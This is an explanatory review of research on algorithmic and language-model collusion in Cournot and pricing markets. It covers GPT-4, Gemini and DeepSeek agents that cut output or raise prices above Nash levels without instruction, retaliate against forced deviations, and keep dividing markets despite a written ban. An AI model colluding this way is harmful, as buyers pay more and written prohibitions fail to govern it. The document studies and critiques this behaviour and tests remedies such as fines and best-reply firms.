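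The firms faced a price of 40 − Q, where Q is their total output, and a unit cost of 4. Each could make up to 40 units. Two firms would make 24 units in total in the Nash equilibrium and 18 under full collusion. The programs made less than the Nash total without being told to collude. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) notes that they could do so even without any memory of what their rivals had done.

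The result depends on how the programs learn. *Modelling Cournot Games as Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits* (2022) repeats the test with simpler programs that try different output levels and record the profit from each. With one rule for experimenting, two firms ended up at the Nash total, and larger groups mostly produced more than the Nash total. With two other rules, output fell below the Nash level.

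Taywade, Harrison and Goldsmith (2022), in *Using Non-Stationary Bandits for Learning in Repeated Cournot Games with Non-Stationary Demand*, tested programs that were given only their own profits as feedback while demand kept changing. Output was often between the Nash and collusive levels but rarely fell to the collusive level, and the programs restricted output less when there were more of them. They also mention a study by Junyi Xu, who used Waltman and Kaymak's market but let firms choose output on a continuous scale. Xu's programs converged to the Nash equilibrium.

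Programmers can also design algorithms to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wrote an algorithm that tied its own gain over the Nash profit to its human rival's gain. They report that the rivals came to collude fully.

### Learned punishment or unfinished learning

Economists disagree about why such programs restrict output. The programs may have learned that expanding output provokes a price war, as in the theory of repeated games, or they may not have finished learning.

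Unfinished learning can look a lot like collusion. Suppose two programs without memory choose between 30 and 40 units in the running duopoly, where 40 is the dominant choice. Both have settled on 30 and estimate that it earns 1,800. Each last tried 40 when its rival was also making 40, so it estimates that 40 earns only 1,600. If one of them tries 40 again, it earns 2,000. But if it moves its estimate only a tenth of the way towards each new result, the estimate rises to just 1,640, and it would take seven such tries for 40 to look better than 30. A pair that rarely experiments can therefore stay at 30 for a very long time, although neither would punish the other for switching to 40.

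*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) shows that simple learners of this kind can learn to collude even in games with a dominant strategy. According to *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, such collusion eventually gives way to the Nash equilibrium, but often very slowly. The collusion cannot last if the programs also update their estimates for the actions they did not take. In the example, the estimate for 40 would then overtake the one for 30 after seven periods.

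Researchers look for three signs that programs have learned to punish:

- **Memory.** A program cannot punish a rival if it does not remember what the rival did. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses the term "spurious" collusion for high prices among programs without memory.
- **Patience.** Punishment only deters a program that values future profit, so collusion should weaken as the discount factor falls.
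- **Response to a forced deviation.** Researchers override one program for a single period and watch the other. In a well-known 2020 study of price-setting programs by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, the rival cut its price after a forced price cut, and both prices then recovered.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) recounts that critics have shown that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same response. They conclude that a proper test must check every possible deviation. This is feasible with two prices, since a program that remembers one period has only 16 possible strategies. But with the 15 prices in the disputed experiments, the number has 265 digits.

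A forced deviation may be easier to interpret in a Cournot market. Suppose researchers make one of two colluding firms produce 45 units instead of 30. If the rival expects 45 again and cares only about its profit in the next period, it will raise its output to 37.5, its best reply. Only an output above 37.5 would mean that the rival was giving up profit to hurt the firm that deviated.

The right remedy may depend on which explanation is correct. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that what it calls naive collusion is generally not an equilibrium, so a rival that learns better could profit by breaking it. Collusion sustained by punishment can survive even against such a rival.

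Changing the learning algorithm can also help prevent collusion. In a price-setting duopoly in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), Q-learning reached collusive prices, while two standard no-regret algorithms reached the Nash equilibrium. But the paper proves that other no-regret algorithms can reach arbitrarily high prices. This cannot happen in the linear Cournot game, where Even-Dar and colleagues proved that no-regret learning brings average outputs to the Nash level.

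### Language models that choose output and investment

A language model such as GPT-4 can act as a firm without any training in the market. The experimenter describes the market in a prompt, reports the results of each period and asks for the next decision. The model does not remember earlier periods. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an influential 300-period experiment in which price-setting GPT-4 agents therefore wrote down plans and insights to read the next time.

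Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, adapted this design to a market in which firms choose quantities. In their duopoly, buyers spend 300 in total whatever the price, so price = 300/Q. Each firm can also invest up to 15 per period. Investing the full 15 halves its unit cost from 1 to 0.50 for that period. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm invests 15, produces 150 units, sells them at a price of 1 and makes a profit of 60.

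The agents saw their own past decisions and costs, total output, the price and their profits, but not the demand curve. They were instructed to maximize profit, and the prompt did not mention cooperation.

Deshpande and Jacobson first tested the models against simpler rivals. Against a firm that always produced its Nash output, GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs, GPT-4o in two and GPT-4 Turbo in one. GPT-4 also reached the Nash price against a firm that played a best reply to the previous period's output.

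Two GPT-4 agents made less when they faced each other. Over the last 50 periods of nine runs, average prices ranged from 10 per cent to over 80 per cent above the Nash price, and some individual prices were more than double it. Deshpande and Jacobson write in their abstract that prices rose "up to 200% above" the Nash level, which would mean they tripled, but the results better fit the wording in their introduction, "up to 200% of" the Nash price.

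At 1.8 times the Nash price, two equal firms would make about 83 units each and earn about 93 instead of 60. Any further cut in output would also raise their profits, because buyers' total spending never changes. This market therefore has no positive collusive output to compare the agents with.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents held back deliberately. The agents' investment stayed close to the most profitable level, so they seemed able to optimize. If they had played best replies, they would have reached the Nash output from any point in the runs in about three rounds. From 83 units each, for instance, the firms would have gone to 140 and then to almost 150.

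These checks do not settle the question. A firm needs to know the demand curve to work out its best reply, but the agents had to infer the curve from their results. If both happen to cut output in the same period, both see their profits rise, and each may attribute the gain to its own cut. Participants in the study by Friedman and colleagues followed a similar rule, and many of them ended up colluding. GPT-4 reached the Nash output when its rival did not hold back, which is better evidence of deliberate restraint. But none of these tests shows how one GPT-4 agent would respond if another suddenly expanded its output.

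### Retaliation in a linear Cournot game

Yao and colleagues tried a forced deviation with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model released in February 2026. Two agents played a linear Cournot game with A = 15 and b = 1, so each agent's output is 5 at the Nash equilibrium and 3.75 under collusion.

Both agents started at 5 units. One cut its output to 4 in the second round and then to 3.75. The other followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. The researchers then forced one agent to produce 5.625, which is the best reply to 3.75, and the other responded with 5. When they forced that agent down to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75.

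The best reply to 5.625 is about 4.69, so by producing 5 the agent gave up immediate profit to retaliate, though only about 0.1 out of a possible 22. Since 5 is also the Nash output, its response looks more like Friedman's return to Nash than an attempt to hurt the other agent as much as possible.

Cooperation weakened towards the end of the game. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in the second-last round, and an agent played an exact best reply in the last round. Agents reasoning by backward induction would not have cooperated even in the first round.

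Yao and colleagues gave their agents more help than Deshpande and Jacobson did. Agents told to maximize only the current round's profit reached the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximize their total profit over several rounds changed their outputs slowly, and the result depended on where they started. They cooperated reliably when the prompt also made clear that one agent's gain need not be another's loss.

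The paper also prints the prompt for a companion game in which agents bid for a shared resource. This prompt explains that everyone gains if all bid less, and tells the agent to match low bids and punish a rival that exploits it. If the Cournot agents had similar instructions, the experiment shows that they can carry out a collusive plan, but not that they would think of one themselves.

The agents also needed detailed information to cooperate. In games with more than two agents, cooperation failed and their choices became erratic when they saw only total output.

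### More agents and different agents

Deshpande and Jacobson also ran markets with five GPT-4 firms whose Nash market shares ranged from 35 per cent to 5 per cent. Average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash price, a smaller rise than in most of the duopolies. The four larger firms produced less than their Nash outputs, while the smallest produced more and at times earned over twice its Nash profit. The smallest firm could benefit from the others' lower output without a clever strategy, because it had the highest unit cost, 0.95, and a rise in price from 1 to 1.20 would increase its margin fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.25.

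*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varies the number of identical agents in a market. The agents set prices instead of quantities, and buyers see their products as imperfect substitutes, so the Nash price is above marginal cost. Most of the experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

The paper compares every price with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. But the Nash price falls as the number of sellers rises, so the third column below lists the lower benchmarks given by the paper's demand formula.

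| Sellers | Average price | Nash price for that number | Rise over 1.47 | Rise over own Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

By the paper's measure, collusion almost disappears with five sellers. Their prices are still about 15 per cent above the right benchmark, although they never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods. The most striking result is that three sellers raised prices more than two did. In Cournot experiments, groups of three people who cannot talk usually end up close to the Nash equilibrium, but they choose quantities rather than prices, so the comparison is loose.

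*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also pairs unlike agents:

- Two agents that both valued future profit raised the price by 22 per cent, but only by 10 per cent if one of them cared only about the current period.
- If one agent could not see its rival's past prices, the rise was 7 per cent.
- Against a Q-learning program, it was 2 per cent if the program had stopped learning and 8 per cent if it was still learning.
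- A large and a small version of the same model raised the price by 21 per cent. The smaller one learned to follow the larger one's price.

The governance study described below found that language models from different companies divided markets about as readily as two copies of the same model, so using different models does not necessarily protect buyers. A Q-learning program seems to disrupt collusion because it does not respond to a rival's restraint as a language model does.

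All these models are less advanced than the leading public models of late 2026, which include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Deshpande and Jacobson ran their experiments between August 2024 and March 2025. Newer models do not all behave like older ones. GPT-4 was better than the later GPT-4o at finding the Nash equilibrium, but in the price-setting market, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini raised prices by 57 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the DeepSeek model. A more capable model should be better both at working out a collusive plan and at identifying when breaking it would be profitable. We cannot tell from these results which ability would matter more.

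### Making the largest firms play best replies

Deshpande and Jacobson tested a remedy in their market of five firms. They replaced the largest firm's language model with a program that always played a best reply to the previous period, and prices moved towards the Nash level. When they also replaced the model of the second-largest firm, which together with the largest had 60 per cent of the market, prices were almost exactly at that level. In a similar market with six firms, average prices were up to 15 per cent above the Nash level with no models replaced, within 5 per cent of it with one replaced, and at the Nash level with two replaced.

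The linear game shows why two firms that play best replies can be enough to prevent collusion. In the running example with five identical firms, each produces 20 units and earns 400 in the Nash equilibrium. If one firm always plays best replies, the other four can still gain by cutting output together to 15 units each. The fifth firm expands to 30, the price rises from 30 to 40, and the four earn 450 each. If two firms play best replies, the remaining three cannot gain by cutting output. Their most profitable joint output is 60 units, or 20 each, as in the Nash equilibrium. If they produced less, the other two would expand and the three would earn less.

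The remedy has limits. The Nash price in the five-firm market is well above the largest firm's unit cost of 0.65. A regulator would also have to know the firm's costs and demand well enough to check that it was playing best replies, and Deshpande and Jacobson accept that enforcing the rule in a changing market may be difficult. Extending the rule to every firm could backfire, because output can swing more and more widely when four or more firms all play best replies at once.

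### Written bans and fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with a system of automatic fines. The market has two firms and two goods. Each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are reversed. The price of each good is 100 minus half its total output.

In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the good that costs it less to produce and 27 of the other, and both goods sell for about 63. If each firm makes only its lower-cost good and charges the monopoly price of 70, its profit rises from about 1,444 to 1,800 a round. This is market division, a form of collusion in which each firm leaves part of the market to its rival.

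The study tested GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules. In the first, agents maximized profit. In the second, the prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output.

In the third, a program checked each round's sales for signs of coordination. It could issue a warning, then fine a firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally suspend it from the market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the published set of rules a governance graph, because it maps the steps from one penalty to the next and back to good standing. Even the lowest fine, 630 on a profit of 1,800, exceeds the 356 a firm gains from dividing the market. It would deter a profit-maximizing firm if it were imposed at least 57 per cent of the time the firm colluded.

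They rated each run from 0 to 4 according to how much the firms specialized and how concentrated sales of each good were, relative to the Nash equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Warnings and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with the most severe rating | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The ban made little difference, and with two GPT-5 Mini agents the average rating was higher with the ban than without it. Fines worked much better. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

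However, these ratings do not account for price. In the 2024 experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, each firm often settled at about 80 units of the good it could make more cheaply and 5 of the other. Total output of each good is then 85, and the price is 57.50, below the Nash price. The ratings would still class this as severe collusion. Firms that specialize also produce more cheaply, so a fine that makes them diversify can raise costs. The later study therefore shows that fines can change how agents divide a market, but it does not show that buyers paid less.

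A written instruction did work in the price-setting market. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, patient agents' prices fell from 57 per cent above the Nash price to 29 per cent below it, close to marginal cost. Perhaps this instruction was easier to follow because agents only had to charge less, whereas to obey the ban on market division, firms had to make a good they were less efficient at producing. But GPT-5-mini agents that cared only about the current period also priced 29 per cent below Nash without any ban, so these prices partly reflect the model's errors. Firms that profit from collusion also have little reason to add such an instruction.

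### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

These studies use different measures of success. Yao and colleagues count only the agents' own payoffs. Deshpande and Jacobson look at prices and profits, and treat prices above the Nash level as harmful. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues look mainly at market shares. None of them adds the buyers' surplus to the agents' payoffs.

In Deshpande and Jacobson's duopoly, raising the price to 1.8 times the Nash level increases the two firms' combined payoff by about 67 and costs buyers about 176. A researcher who counted only the agents' payoffs would conclude that cooperation had succeeded, even though buyers lost more than the firms gained.

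This is a problem for cooperative AI, which aims to build agents that can find and keep to mutually beneficial arrangements. The Gemini agents showed many of the abilities it tries to develop. One took the first step at some cost to itself, the other reciprocated, and they resumed cooperating after a breach. The same abilities would help two fishing crews share a fishery without necessarily harming anyone else, but when two sellers use them, their customers pay more.

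An agent may be unable to tell these situations apart, because their payoffs can be identical and the basic prompt for the Cournot game gives only the payoff formula, without mentioning buyers. Refusing to cooperate whenever payoffs have this form would protect buyers but ruin the fishery, so the agent needs to know who its restraint would harm.

Researchers could include buyers' surplus when they train or score agents. But total surplus is highest at the Walrasian output, where the firms make no profit, so a firm that can choose its own agent would have no reason to pick one trained to maximize total surplus.
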